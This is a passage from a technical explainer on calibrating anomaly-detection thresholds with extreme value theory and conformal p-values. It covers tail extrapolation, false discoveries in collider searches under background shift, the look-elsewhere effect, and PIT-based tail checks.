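P(S − u > y | S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ is a scale parameter that depends on u, and ξ is a shape parameter that, in the limit, does not depend on u. This result, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, gives a limiting distribution for extremes, roughly as the central limit theorem does for averages.

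The sign of ξ separates three kinds of tail, and each has a simple case in which the formula is exact.

- **ξ > 0: a power law.** If P(S > s) = s^−α, then P(S > u + y | S > u) = ((u + y)/u)^−α = (1 + y/u)^−α. This is the formula with ξ = 1/α and σ = u/α.
- **ξ = 0: an exponential tail.** The formula turns into its limit, exp(−y/σ). Exponential scores fit it exactly, because their excesses over any threshold have the same distribution as the scores themselves.
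- **ξ < 0: a tail that ends.** No score can exceed u + σ/|ξ|. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have ξ = −1.

A Gaussian tail approaches the exponential case, ξ = 0, but never matches it exactly. The theorem applies whenever the largest of n scores, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution as n grows. Most continuous distributions in textbooks meet this condition, but a tail that falls as slowly as 1/log s does not.

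### Peaks over threshold

The usual way to apply the theorem is the peaks-over-threshold method:

1. Score n normal readings and choose u, for example the 98th percentile of the scores.
2. Subtract u from each of the N_u scores above it.
3. Fit σ and ξ to these excesses by maximum likelihood.
4. Estimate the tail probability of any score s above u by multiplying the share of scores above u by the fitted curve: P(S > s) ≈ (N_u/n)(1 + ξ(s − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).
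5. Set this equal to the target false alarm rate q and solve for the threshold: z = u + (σ/ξ)[(N_u/(nq))^ξ − 1].

Scores below u affect the result only through the ratio N_u/n, so the bulk of the data no longer dominates the fit.

Siffer and colleagues adapted the method to streams of data with an algorithm called SPOT. They knew of no earlier work that used extreme value theory to detect outliers in streams. SPOT runs the five steps on about the first 1,000 values, then flags any new value above z. If a value lies between u and z, SPOT adds the excess to its collection and fits the curve again. Anything lower only raises the count n. The operator sets q, which Siffer and colleagues call the risk, and does not have to choose z by hand.

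SPOT starts with only about 20 excesses, so its first threshold is rough. It also leaves every flagged value out of later fits. This keeps real anomalies from raising the threshold, but it removes the false alarms too, which are the largest normal values. The tail then looks shorter than it is, as it does when the top calibration scores are deleted. With u at the 98th percentile, about one normal excess in 20 is removed when q = 1 in 1,000, but only one in 20,000 when q = 1 in a million, which hardly matters.

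In a test on network traffic, Siffer and colleagues set q to 1 in 10,000 and monitored the share of packets requesting a new connection in each 50-millisecond window. SPOT caught 86 per cent of the malicious flows with a false positive rate just under 4 per cent. That rate neither contradicts nor confirms q, because it counts all the harmless flows in any flagged window, whereas q refers to windows.

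Some later detectors modify the threshold after the fit. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) multiplies SPOT's threshold by a factor, so q becomes a tuning parameter rather than a predicted false alarm rate.

### A threshold for one false alarm in a million

Suppose 200 of the operator's 10,000 calibration scores exceed u, and σ = 1. The table gives the distance from u to the threshold for several targets. The last column shows what happens if the operator assumes ξ = 0 when it is really 0.2.

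| Target false alarm rate | Threshold if ξ = 0 | Threshold if ξ = 0.1 | Threshold if ξ = 0.2 | Actual ÷ target if ξ is wrongly set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | u + 3.0 | u + 3.5 | u + 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | u + 5.3 | u + 7.0 | u + 9.4 | 5.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | u + 7.6 | u + 11.4 | u + 17.9 | 20 |
| 1 in 1 million | u + 9.9 | u + 16.9 | u + 31.2 | 85 |

Two hundred excesses are too few to determine which column to use. For large samples, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√N_u, or 0.08 here. If the estimate is 0.1, a 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.25, so the data are compatible with a power law, an exponential tail and a tail that ends. Even if ξ is assumed to be zero and is really 0.08, just one standard error higher, the actual rate would be 1.4 times the target at 1 in 1,000 and 14 times the target at 1 in a million.

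These figures hold σ fixed. In practice, the estimates of σ and ξ tend to err in opposite directions, which slightly reduces the error in the threshold. When both are estimated and the true ξ is 0.1, the one-in-a-million threshold is u + 16.9, with a standard error of about 6.5. If the threshold is overestimated at u + 31, the detector misses every fault that scores between 17 and 31 above u.

### Stated and actual rates in experiments

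Siffer and colleagues tested SPOT on 100 simulated streams of 15,000 standard Gaussian values, with q = 1 in 1,000. The threshold came close to the correct 3.09, and the average error shrank as values accumulated. But a small error in the threshold causes a proportionally larger error in the false-alarm rate. A threshold 5 per cent too low, at 2.94, would give 1.7 false alarms per 1,000 instead of 1. The test also involves little extrapolation, because a stream of 15,000 values contains about 15 beyond the correct threshold.

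*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) reports target and actual rates on real data. The detector fits a mixture of Gaussians to 60 per cent of the normal data, uses the negative log density as its score, and sets thresholds with the peaks-over-threshold method. The rates are averages over five random splits, measured on normal data outside the training set.

| Dataset | Dimensions | Actual rate, target 1 per cent | Actual rate, target 0.1 per cent | Anomalies caught, target 0.1 per cent |
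|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http | 3 | 0.96 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 100 per cent |
| KDD-smtp | 3 | 1.06 per cent | 0.07 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Mammography | 6 | 1.08 per cent | 0.16 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Shuttle | 9 | 1.14 per cent | 0.09 per cent | 96 per cent |
| Pendigits | 16 | 1.12 per cent | 0.16 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Satellite | 36 | 1.78 per cent | 0.38 per cent | 51 per cent |
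| Optdigits | 64 | 4.13 per cent | 1.21 per cent | 1 per cent |

Thresholds set for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate work well on data with up to 16 dimensions. When the target is 0.1 per cent, Mammography and Pendigits each have two or three more false alarms per split than expected, which may be chance. The actual rate is nearly four times the 0.1 per cent target on Satellite and twelve times the target on Optdigits. At that threshold, the Optdigits detector flags a slightly larger share of normal data than of anomalies.

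Asadi attributes the overshoot to the difficulty of estimating densities in many dimensions. Extrapolation is unlikely to be the main cause, because the Optdigits rate is already four times too high at 1 per cent, where about 30 of the roughly 3,000 training scores lie beyond the threshold. A more specific explanation is that Asadi fitted the thresholds to the training scores. In 64 dimensions, a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix has 2,144 adjustable parameters, so the mixture can fit its training readings much more closely than new ones. New normal readings then score higher than the training readings, which violates the exchangeability that conformal calibration relies on. Fitting the thresholds to held-out scores would remove this problem but would not fix the detector's poor power.

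The target rates in this table go no lower than one in 1,000. Asadi notes that the method extends in principle to rates too low to estimate by counting, but did not test any. The worked example suggests why success at one in 1,000 is weak evidence that the method would work at those rates. The error in ξ that multiplies false alarms by 85 at one in a million less than doubles them at one in 1,000.

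### The detector helps determine ξ

The theorem applies to the scores, so ξ depends on both the pump and the model that produced them. If the readings have a power-law tail, with P(|X| > x) falling as x^−3, their true density falls as x^−4. A score equal to the negative logarithm of that density grows as 4 log x, and the tail probability of a score s falls as exp(−3s/4), which gives ξ = 0. If the operator scores the same readings with a Gaussian density instead, the score is x²/2 plus a constant, and its tail probability falls as s^(−3/2), which gives ξ = 2/3.

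The GPD covers both cases, so it can calibrate scores from a badly wrong density. *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) argues this for negative log densities, which it calls surprisals, provided extreme value theory applies to them.

Sometimes the way a score is defined fixes the sign of ξ in advance. Lookout, an anomaly detection algorithm, scores each observation by the negative log of a kernel density estimate and fits a GPD to the highest tenth of these scores. Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner (2026), in *When lookout sees crackle*, revised the algorithm after noticing that the scores have an upper bound. The density estimate at each observation includes the peak of that observation's own kernel. If the peak has height K₀, the estimated density at any of n observations is at least K₀/n, when all the other kernels are too far away to contribute, and at most K₀, when all the observations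 coincide. The scores therefore lie in an interval of width log n, which is 9.2 for 10,000 observations.

A distribution with a ceiling can't have a positive ξ, so the revised algorithm restricts the fit to ξ ≤ 0. Hyndman and colleagues report that this makes the fit more stable. The restriction rules out the third and fourth columns of the threshold table. However, the ceiling comes from the kernel arithmetic, so it would exist even if the readings followed a Cauchy distribution. An isolated observation gets practically the same score whether it lies 100 or 100 million units from its neighbours, and the ceiling itself shifts as observations accumulate.

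Lookout then removes each observation's own kernel before computing its p-value, which lifts the ceiling on its score. An isolated observation can now score far above anything in the fit, and if the fitted ξ is negative, any score above u + σ/|ξ| gets a p-value of exactly zero. This helps expose anomalies, but it affects isolated normal readings in the same way. Removing a kernel can only lower the density, so the scores lookout tests are never lower than those it fitted, which raises the false alarm rate. In one demonstration with three clusters of normal points, the old version flagged four of these points and the new version flagged ten. In most of the simulations, though, the new version found at least as many anomalies as the old one.

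Working with a single score avoids the stronger assumption of multivariate regular variation, which is common in methods that extrapolate in several dimensions at once. Under this assumption, all the coordinates have power-law tails with the same exponent. Clémençon, Fernándes and colleagues (2026) say in *Polar Depth for Potentially Heavy-Tailed Data* that this rarely holds outside financial returns.

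### When extrapolation is justified

Many operators don't need extreme value theory. Deng calculates that 299 representative and effectively independent normal units are enough to set a threshold for a 1 per cent false alarm rate with 95 per cent confidence, without any assumption about the tail. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits a GPD to the top 2 per cent of scores in each time window and aims for 1 per cent, so its threshold falls in the middle of the excesses, where the fitted curve only smooths the data. The paper states that this target is not a guaranteed false positive rate. *DANTE* (2026), a pipeline that looks for unusual signals in data from the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, had 150,000 normal segments. Its first version used the 99th percentile of their scores as the threshold, to avoid imposing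 a tail model on overlapping scores.

When the target does lie beyond the data, the operator has to choose the point u where the tail begins. Raising u makes the GPD a better approximation but leaves fewer excesses, which makes the estimate of ξ noisier. Siffer and colleagues use the 98th percentile and say that the exact value is not crucial as long as it is high enough. But for a Gaussian, the approximation improves slowly as u rises. Suppose the scores are standard Gaussian, u is the 98th percentile (2.05), and the operator has unlimited data. A GPD that matches the mean and variance of the excesses has ξ = −0.11, although ξ should approach 0 as u rises. This GPD puts the one-in-a-million threshold at 4.54 instead of the correct 4.75, so scores exceed it at a rate of 2.8 in a million.

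Knowing that the limiting value of ξ is 0 doesn't help here. If the operator fixes ξ at 0 and matches only the mean excess, the threshold rises to 5.69 and the actual rate drops to about 6 in a billion, more than 150 times too low. The fitted ξ describes the tail over the range of the excesses, while the limiting value describes it much farther out.

Dependence between readings reduces the information in the excesses. If the pump's extreme readings come in runs of ten, 200 excesses contain about 20 separate episodes, and the standard error of ξ is closer to 0.25 than 0.08. A common remedy, declustering, keeps only the highest reading in each run. The method then estimates how often episodes occur. Slow changes in the pump are harder to deal with. Siffer and colleagues' version for drifting data subtracts a moving average first. On satellite measurements of a magnetic field, its upper threshold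 stayed too high after about 9,000 minutes because it was still based on large upward peaks from an earlier period. Keeping only recent peaks would fix this, but it would also discard data needed for a stable estimate of ξ.

An appendix to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) sets sensible conditions for a threshold of this kind. The developer should check that the fit is stable as u changes, carry the uncertainty in σ and ξ through to the threshold, account for dependence, and measure the false alarm rate once on untouched data. If the fit is unstable, the threshold is only an empirical operating point. But confirming a target rate of one in a million on untouched data takes about 3 million alarm-free readings, and an operator with that much data would have little need for the GPD.

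Combining the method with conformal prediction does not remove this gap. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) fits a GPD to the calibration scores to get prediction intervals at confidence levels too high to get from the scores' ranks alone. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the coverage of such a method as asymptotic and dependent on assumptions, whereas the ordinary conformal guarantee holds for any sample size.

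Extrapolating by one order of magnitude seems defensible if the fit is stable and the operator can tolerate a rate several times too high or too low. In the worked example, a target rate of 1 in 100,000 is ten times lower than 10,000 scores can measure directly, and an error of one standard error in ξ makes the actual rate about five times too high. At one in a million, the threshold depends so heavily on ξ that the operator should report a range of thresholds or rates, or collect more data.

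All of this assumes that the rarest normal readings arise in the same way as the merely unusual ones. The rare cold starts in the earlier example break that assumption. A calibration set of 10,000 readings may well contain no cold starts, in which case its excesses look like those of a Gaussian. Even a perfect extrapolation from that Gaussian would put the threshold for one false alarm per million readings at 4.9 from zero, where cold starts alone cause about 60. The theorem still holds for this pump, but only for u above about 4, where cold starts become the main source of extreme readings, and 10,000 readings include an average of only 1.3 that far out. No check on the other excesses can reveal the problem, so the operator has to know about cold starts from experience with pumps.

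## How does a small calibration error become a false discovery?

Twice as many false alarms as planned may only waste a pump operator's time. In a search for new particles, a much smaller error can look like a discovery, because physicists compare the number of particle collisions, or events, that a detector flags with the number that known processes should produce. Events from known processes are called background, and they are the normal data in such a search.

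Suppose a threshold is meant to flag a share α of the background. Among n background events, the expected number of flags is αn, with a standard deviation of √(nα(1−α)) if the events are independent. The significance of an observed count k, in sigma, is therefore

Z = (k − αn)/√(nα(1−α)).

If the actual false alarm rate is α + b, the count exceeds its expected value by about bn, so Z is about b√n/√(α(1−α)). Collecting more events does not change b, but it increases Z in proportion to √n. With 62,000 events and α = 5 per cent, an actual rate of 5.44 per cent produces a five-sigma excess without any new particle.

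A small calibration error can arise when the background changes between calibration and testing, or when physicists test an anomaly detector on its training data. Two recent studies measured these effects using simulated collisions from the same public benchmark.

### Looking for a bump

When two protons collide, they often produce two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. Physicists use the jets' energies and directions to calculate the dijet mass, which is the mass a single particle would need to have produced both jets. Ordinary collisions give a smoothly falling distribution of dijet masses. A new heavy particle that decays into two jets would add a bump near its mass.

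To look for a bump, physicists compare a range of masses (the signal region) with the masses on either side (the sidebands). They can't predict the background precisely enough from theory, so they estimate it from the sidebands, where the new particle should be rare.

The LHC Olympics data, from a 2020 anomaly detection challenge, simulate such a search at the Large Hadron Collider. They contain ordinary two-jet events and events from an invented particle with a mass of 3.5 TeV, about 3,700 times that of a proton. Every event has a label, so researchers can check how often an anomaly detector wrongly flags an ordinary event.

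Araz and Spannowsky used a signal region from 3.3 to 3.7 TeV. They trained boosted decision trees, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to tell signal-region events from sideband events. The inputs were the mass of the lighter jet, the difference between the two jet masses, and, for each jet, a measure of how clearly it splits into two prongs. If the background looks the same in both regions, only the new particle distinguishes them, so the classifier's output can serve as an anomaly score. They tested the classifier on 62,000 signal-region events held out from training, 377 of which came from the new particle.

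### Background that changes with mass

Araz and Spannowsky gave each test event a conformal p-value, its rank among 380,000 sideband events. At most about 5 per cent of the background events in the signal region should have had a p-value of 0.05 or less, but 8.7 ± 0.2 per cent did.

Exchangeability had failed because jets look slightly different at different dijet masses, and a classifier that learns to separate two mass ranges picks up these differences. The dijet mass was not one of its inputs, but the jet properties carried some of the same information. The average background score rose only from 0.283 in the sidebands to 0.292 in the signal region. When Araz and Spannowsky calibrated half of the signal-region background against the other half, the false alarm rate was 4.5 per cent, so the error came from calibrating on the sidebands. Physicists can't make that comparison in a real search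 because they can't label the background events in the signal region.

The table shows how the count of background events changes when the actual rate is 8.7 per cent instead of the stated 5 per cent.

| Background events | Expected flags | Actual flags | Apparent excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 9 | 1.7 sigma |
| 1,000 | 50 | 87 | 5.4 sigma |
| 10,000 | 500 | 870 | 17 sigma |
| 62,000 | 3,100 | 5,394 | 42 sigma |

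Araz and Spannowsky found an excess of about 46 sigma. The background accounts for about 42 sigma, and flagged signal events probably account for most of the rest. In a related test, about half of the signal events scored above the 5 per cent cut. If half of the 377 signal events did so here, the total would be 45 sigma. Using one calibration set for every event adds variance, but allowing for this lowers the excess only to about 43 sigma, because the main error is in the average count rather than its spread.

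More calibration data won't correct the false alarm rate if the data come from the wrong distribution. Araz and Spannowsky varied the calibration set from 100 to 380,000 sideband events, and the false alarm rate stayed at about 8.7 per cent. A larger set gives a more precise estimate of the threshold that 5 per cent of sideband events exceed, but that threshold is still wrong for the signal region.

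The standard method, which compares the count with a predicted background, can fail in the same way. Araz and Spannowsky also used these data to see what happens when the predicted background is 10 per cent too low. A test with a stated false alarm rate of 5 per cent then detected an excess in about 42 per cent of background-only samples.

### Reweighting the calibration data

If physicists know how the background differs between the two regions, they can give more weight to the calibration events that resemble the new background. Let w(x) be the density of x among new normal data divided by its density in the calibration data. For a new observation x with score s, the weighted conformal p-value is

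p = [w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ) over calibration data with sᵢ ≥ s] / [w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ) over all calibration data].

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. If the change affects only how often each kind of observation occurs (a covariate shift), the correct weights again keep the false alarm rate at or below α.

For example, suppose a pump's calibration set has 900 readings under light load and 100 under heavy load, but the pump now spends half its time under heavy load. Light-load readings get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and heavy-load readings a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Suppose 2 of the light-load readings and 8 of the heavy-load readings score higher than a new heavy-load reading. Its ordinary p-value is 11/1,001, or 0.011. Its weighted p-value is (5 + 2 × 0.56 + 8 × 5)/(5 + 1,000), or 0.046.

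Araz and Spannowsky had to estimate the weights, so they trained a second classifier to separate signal-region events from sideband events using only the anomaly score, without labels for signal and background. With these weights, the false alarm rate returned to 5.0 per cent and the excess fell from 46 sigma to 0.2 sigma.

The weights also made real signals harder to find. In tests, they raised the median p-value of signal events from 0.049 to 0.087 when signal made up 1 per cent of the signal region, and from 0.048 to 0.105 when it made up 5 per cent. They made the smallest possible p-value about 2.4 times higher.

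This loss of power is inherent in the method because the second classifier learns from all signal-region events, including any signal. If it estimated the weights perfectly, the reweighted sideband scores would have the same distribution as the signal-region scores. About 5 per cent of signal-region events would then have p-values below 0.05, however much signal the region contained. The measured loss is close to this limit. With 5 per cent signal, 8.7 per cent of the background and about half of the signal score above the original cut. Together they make up 10.8 per cent of all events in the region, close to the median weighted p-value of 0.105.

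The remaining 0.2 sigma is weak evidence that no signal is present. There were 377 signal events, which would have produced an excess of about 3.2 sigma with a perfect background estimate. The evidence that most of the 46 sigma was false comes from the labels.

The weights also have to be very accurate. With the largest calibration sets, the weighted rate settled a few tenths of a percentage point above 5 per cent. Araz and Spannowsky attribute this excess to errors in the estimated weights and consider it immaterial. It was only about one standard error, but in a sample of 62,000 events, an error of 0.3 percentage points in the rate would shift the count by 3.4 sigma.

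Another remedy is to calibrate separately for each known condition, which statisticians call Mondrian calibration. In a simulated example with six mass ranges, a single calibration set gave the right false alarm rate overall. But the average p-value of background events, which should be 0.5, ranged from 0.66 in the lowest mass range to 0.33 in the highest. Separate calibration sets brought it back to 0.5 in every range. This method needs normal data from each condition, so it can't supply clean background for a signal region that may contain signal. It also divides the data among the conditions. If one pump reading in 10,000 comes from a cold start, collecting 1,000 cold-start readings takes about 10 million readings.

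### A blind scan and two further tests

Physicists usually don't know the mass of the particle they are looking for, so Araz and Spannowsky split the range from 2.9 to 4.9 TeV into five windows and treated each in turn as the signal region, with the neighbouring windows as sidebands. They retrained the classifier for each window and averaged the results over 50 runs.

In the window that contained the particle, the standard method gave 11.4 sigma and unweighted conformal p-values gave 10.5, where a perfect background estimate would have given about 2.9. Both methods also found excesses of around 5 sigma in the windows on either side, which contained almost no signal. The false alarm rate was only about 5.7 per cent, because adjacent windows resemble each other more than the full sidebands resemble the signal region, but that was still enough to produce false discoveries.

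The weighted method found no significant excess anywhere. Its result in the correct window was between 1.3 and 1.9 sigma, depending on how Araz and Spannowsky calculated the expected spread of the count.

They then tested the complete weighted procedure on background-only samples, retraining the classifier and re-estimating the weights each time. They used 500 samples to learn what background normally produces and another 500 to measure false alarms. Of the second 500, about 5.6 per cent had an overall p-value below 0.05. This is consistent with the 5 per cent target, but 500 samples are too few to check a five-sigma threshold.

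Araz and Spannowsky added more signal events to test whether the method could find a real signal. The overall significance was 4.6 sigma when signal amounted to 1.05 per cent of the background, and 7.4 sigma at 1.30 per cent. In both cases, each neighbouring window also contained signal equal to 5 per cent of the added amount. Raising this leakage to 30 per cent lowered the significance to 3.8 and 4.9 sigma, respectively.

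The method can therefore detect some signals, but its success appears to depend on the estimated weights missing part of the signal, because perfect weights would hide a signal of any size. The 7.4 sigma corresponds to a p-value of about 7 in 100 trillion only if the tail is Gaussian, and the expected mean and spread came from about 100 background samples.

Araz and Spannowsky deliberately chose a weak classifier that is especially likely to pick up differences between mass ranges. A detector that depends less on mass should have a smaller calibration error. Their data are simulated, and the method doesn't yet account for uncertainties in how the experiment measures jets.

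The headline counts also use a 5 per cent threshold, which is not far into the tail. At stricter thresholds, the same shift may multiply false alarms by a larger factor, as the error in the width of the pump's distribution did.

### Changed conditions outside physics

New software and different workloads also change what normal operation looks like in computer systems. *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (Islam and Miranskyy, 2026) sets each detector's threshold using only data from its training period, then tests the detector on later data. The paper's score is 100 for ideal detection, 0 for a detector that never raises an alarm, and negative when false alarms outweigh correct detections.

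One study examined two recordings of large computing jobs, each with 2,283 measurements at every time step. In one recording, the later data stayed about as far from the centre of the training data as before, and a neural network scored 94.77. In the other recording, normal data drifted away from that centre. The same type of network flagged the labelled anomalies but raised so many false alarms that it scored −158.57. The score can't be converted into a false alarm rate, so it doesn't show how far the actual rate was from the intended one.

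Factory inspection has similar problems when the lighting or camera position changes. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites a detector whose AUROC was 0.991 on a standard benchmark and 0.710 on one with such changes, but cautions that the benchmarks also contain different objects and defects. The MVTec AD 2 dataset allows a cleaner comparison, because one of its test sets shows the same scenes as another under a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar lighting (*SuperADD*, 2026). *SuperAD* (2025) reports that the MSFlow detector lost 51.1 per cent of its score for locating defects at low false-positive rates when the lighting changed.

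These figures measure how well detectors separate defects from normal images, so choosing a new threshold would not improve them. Han, Chu and colleagues instead use up to eight normal images taken under the new conditions. At each image position, they find how these images' features differ from one another and remove those differences before scoring. On the two benchmarks with changed conditions, this raised AUROC by an average of 13.8 percentage points across seven detectors. The method doesn't solve the threshold problem, because eight calibration images can't give a conformal p-value below 1/9.

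### The cost of looking in many places

False discoveries can occur even if the background never changes and every individual p-value is correct. Suppose physicists look in m independent places and report the smallest p-value, p. Without a signal, the probability that a given place has a larger p-value is 1 − p, so the probability that all of them do is (1 − p)^m. The probability of finding at least one result as extreme as p is therefore

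1 − (1 − p)^m.

With p = 0.002 and m = 25, the probability of a result this extreme in at least one of the 25 places is 0.049. A one-in-500 coincidence in one place is therefore about a one-in-20 coincidence across the whole search. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. The p-value for one place is local, and the p-value for the whole search is global. The trials factor is the global p-value divided by the local one, here about 24. When mp is small, the trials factor is close to m.

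The number of places searched depends on what the analyst includes. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes a search at the CDF experiment that scanned 5,036 mass distributions. If they were all independent, about ten would have p-values below 0.002 by chance.

Overlapping places are harder to count because their p-values are related. In a scan over mass, neighbouring positions share many events, so their p-values rise and fall together. A method by Gross and Vitells estimates the effective number of places from about 100 simulated background-only searches. It counts how often the measure of excess rises above a low threshold during the scan, then uses a known formula to extrapolate to higher thresholds. In one example with effectively 5.58 independent regions, the trials factor was about 22 for a local excess of 3 sigma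 and 36 for one of 5 sigma. The trials factor grows with the size of the excess because scanning also lets the analyst choose the best position within each region.

When the ATLAS experiment discovered the Higgs boson, it reported a local significance of 5.9 sigma. The global significance over masses from 110 to 600 GeV was 5.1 sigma, a drop that corresponds to a trials factor of about 100.

A trials factor does not correct a biased background estimate. Araz and Spannowsky adjusted their largest excess for the five windows they had searched, which lowered the significance of this false excess only from 11.4 to 11.3 sigma.

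### Training as a search

A detector that learns from the data it tests also searches many places, but nobody lists them. Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025) began *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection* with an example in which the places are easy to see. They drew 25,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and divided a square into 25 bins. They then picked the bin with the highest ratio of observed to expected points and calculated its p-value as if they had chosen that bin in advance.

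The p-values were too small even though there was no signal, because the search had picked the bin where chance had produced an excess. The trials factor is probably below 25, since the search picks some bins much more often than others. A corner bin should contain about 213 points and the central bin about 2,415, so the ratio varies more than three times as much in the corners as in the center.

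Training a neural network works in a similar way. Hein and colleagues trained one to separate the data under test from a background sample, then counted how many test events scored above a threshold. Each setting of the network, combined with a threshold, selects some region of the data. Training searches for a setting that separates the samples well, using any differences between them, including those that arise by chance. This overfitting makes the p-values too small.

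Hein and colleagues compared three ways of using the data:

- train and test on the same events;
- train on one set of events and test on another;
- divide the events into five parts, or folds, train on four and test on the fifth, repeat until each fold has served as the test set, and add up the counts.

Each procedure was repeated on background-only data to check how often small p-values occurred. The table shows the results for the Gaussian data. Early stopping means ending training when performance on a separate validation set stops improving, then returning to the best version of the model.

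| Method | Same events | Separate events | Five folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 25 bins | Too small | Calibrated | Too small in the tail |
| Neural network | Too small | Calibrated | Too small in the tail |
| Neural network with early stopping | Too small, but less so | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Boosted trees with early stopping | Far too small | Calibrated | Too small |

Early stopping helps neural networks by ending training before they learn many of the chance differences, but it helps boosted trees much less. A tree sorts events into groups and bases each group's score on the training events in it. If a group should contain equal numbers of events from the two samples, but 26 of its 40 training events happen to come from the data under test, the tree gives the group too high a score, even when the group's boundaries are random.

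The results on LHC Olympics data followed the same pattern, with larger errors wherever calibration had already failed. Hein and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the use of four features instead of two, which creates more ways for an apparent excess to arise by chance. When they tested boosted trees on the data used to train them, some p-values were exactly zero. The same happened with neural networks trained without early stopping.

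Stricter cuts slightly reduced the error on training data. Fewer events pass such a cut, so random variation is larger relative to the bias. The five-fold results show that p-values in the far tail are still not trustworthy.

### Why five folds can fail in the tail

Each fold gives a valid test on its own, because its events had no influence on the detector that scored them. The combined p-value can still be wrong, because it is calculated as if the five results were independent.

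Suppose one bin should contain 200 events but has 260 by chance. If the analyst divides the data into five folds, each has about 52 events in this bin instead of 40. Each training set of four folds has about 208 instead of 160, so all five training sets are likely to select the same bin. The combined count from the test folds is then 260, the same as if the analyst had trained and tested on the same data.

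If the bin has only 215 events, several other bins probably have similar excesses. The selected bin then differs between training sets, so most of the excess disappears from the combined count. Using five folds therefore removes small flukes but can keep the large ones that an analyst might report as a discovery.

Using more folds made the problem worse in every method that Hein and colleagues tested. With two folds, the training sets have no events in common. With five, any two training sets share three quarters of their events, and with ten they share eight ninths, so training on them is more likely to produce the same selection.

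### Calibration against sensitivity

Training and testing on separate data avoids this error but leaves fewer events for each task. An excess that would be 5 sigma in the full dataset is only about 3.5 sigma in half of it, even if the detector is just as good, and it is usually worse because it has less training data. Splitting the data also doesn't prevent errors from a changing background, which produced the false 46 sigma in events that the classifier had never seen.

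To measure the loss, Hein and colleagues added different amounts of signal to the LHC Olympics background and checked how well each detector separated the two. Detectors trained on all the data did best, followed by those trained with five folds, then those trained on half the data. Neural networks with early stopping were the least sensitive overall. They often began to detect the signal only late in training, for example at the 40th pass through the data, but early stopping usually kept a version from the first ten passes.

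Hein and colleagues conclude that five folds are a good compromise if analysts measure and correct the remaining error. They obtained the correction by comparing stated p-values with how often those values occurred in background-only simulations. The correction was fairly small for five folds, but they couldn't fit one for some detectors tested on their own training data. They also assume that the background distribution is known, which analysts can't take for granted in real searches.

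The correction becomes less certain in the far tail, where there are too few simulations. Hein and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of p-values below 0.01 and did not extrapolate beyond a tenth of the smallest frequency observed. According to Grosso and colleagues, checking a five-sigma threshold directly takes around 10 million background-only simulations. For a learned detector, each simulation may require training a new model. The Gross–Vitells shortcut avoids the need for so many simulations in ordinary mass scans, but it relies on mathematical properties that the scores of learned detectors may not have.

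Grosso and colleagues also say that nobody has established how much sensitivity splitting or folding loses compared with full calibration by simulation. Results from Hein and colleagues give some indication, but they come from one simulated signal, with ten runs at each signal strength.

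## How can tail calibration be checked?

Forecasters usually check a predicted distribution with the probability integral transform, or PIT. If F is the model's distribution function, the PIT of a new reading y is F(y), the probability the model gives to a reading of y or lower. If the model is right, a tenth of the readings fall below its 10th percentile, another tenth fall between its 10th and 20th percentiles, and so on, so the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and their histogram is flat. If too many values fall near both 0 and 1, the model's distribution is too narrow. For an anomaly score, the PIT is one minus the p-value, so a flat histogram means normal data give evenly spread p-values.

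### How a flat histogram hides a bad tail

In the earlier cold-start example, one pump reading in 10,000 comes from a cold start, and these readings have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. A model that leaves out cold starts underestimates the false alarm rate at a threshold of 6 by a factor of about 28,000. If an operator checks this model by sorting a million normal readings into a histogram of 20 bars, each covering 5% of the model's distribution, each bar should contain 50,000 readings, give or take about 220. The histogram looks flat because the cold starts add only about 38 readings to each of the two outer bars. It also doesn't show how extreme those readings are, since the top bar counts every reading above the model's 95th percentile equally.

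If the model gives a different distribution for each case, even uniform PIT values don't guarantee that the tails are calibrated. Allen and colleagues show this with an outcome uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A forecaster tosses a coin and predicts a uniform distribution from 0 to 2 on heads, or from −1 to 1 on tails. The PIT values are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 on heads and from 0.5 to 1 on tails, so together they are uniform. But the predicted probability of an outcome above 0.99 is 50.5 per cent on heads and 0.5 per cent on tails. The average is 25.5 per cent, while the true probability is 1 per cent.

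### Occurrence and severity

Allen and colleagues therefore check the tail separately, in two parts. The first concerns how often observations exceed a high threshold t. The occurrence ratio is

(number of observations above t) / (sum of the predicted probabilities of exceeding t).

A ratio of 2 means that extremes occur twice as often as predicted. In anomaly detection, the ratio is the actual false alarm rate divided by the stated one. It rose from 1.5 to 25 when the pump model's width was wrong by a tenth.

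The second part concerns how far the observations go beyond t. For each observation y above t, the excess PIT is

z = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)].

If t has a stated false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and a reading beyond it has a p-value of 1 in 4,000, its excess PIT is 0.75. Excess PIT values should also spread evenly between 0 and 1.

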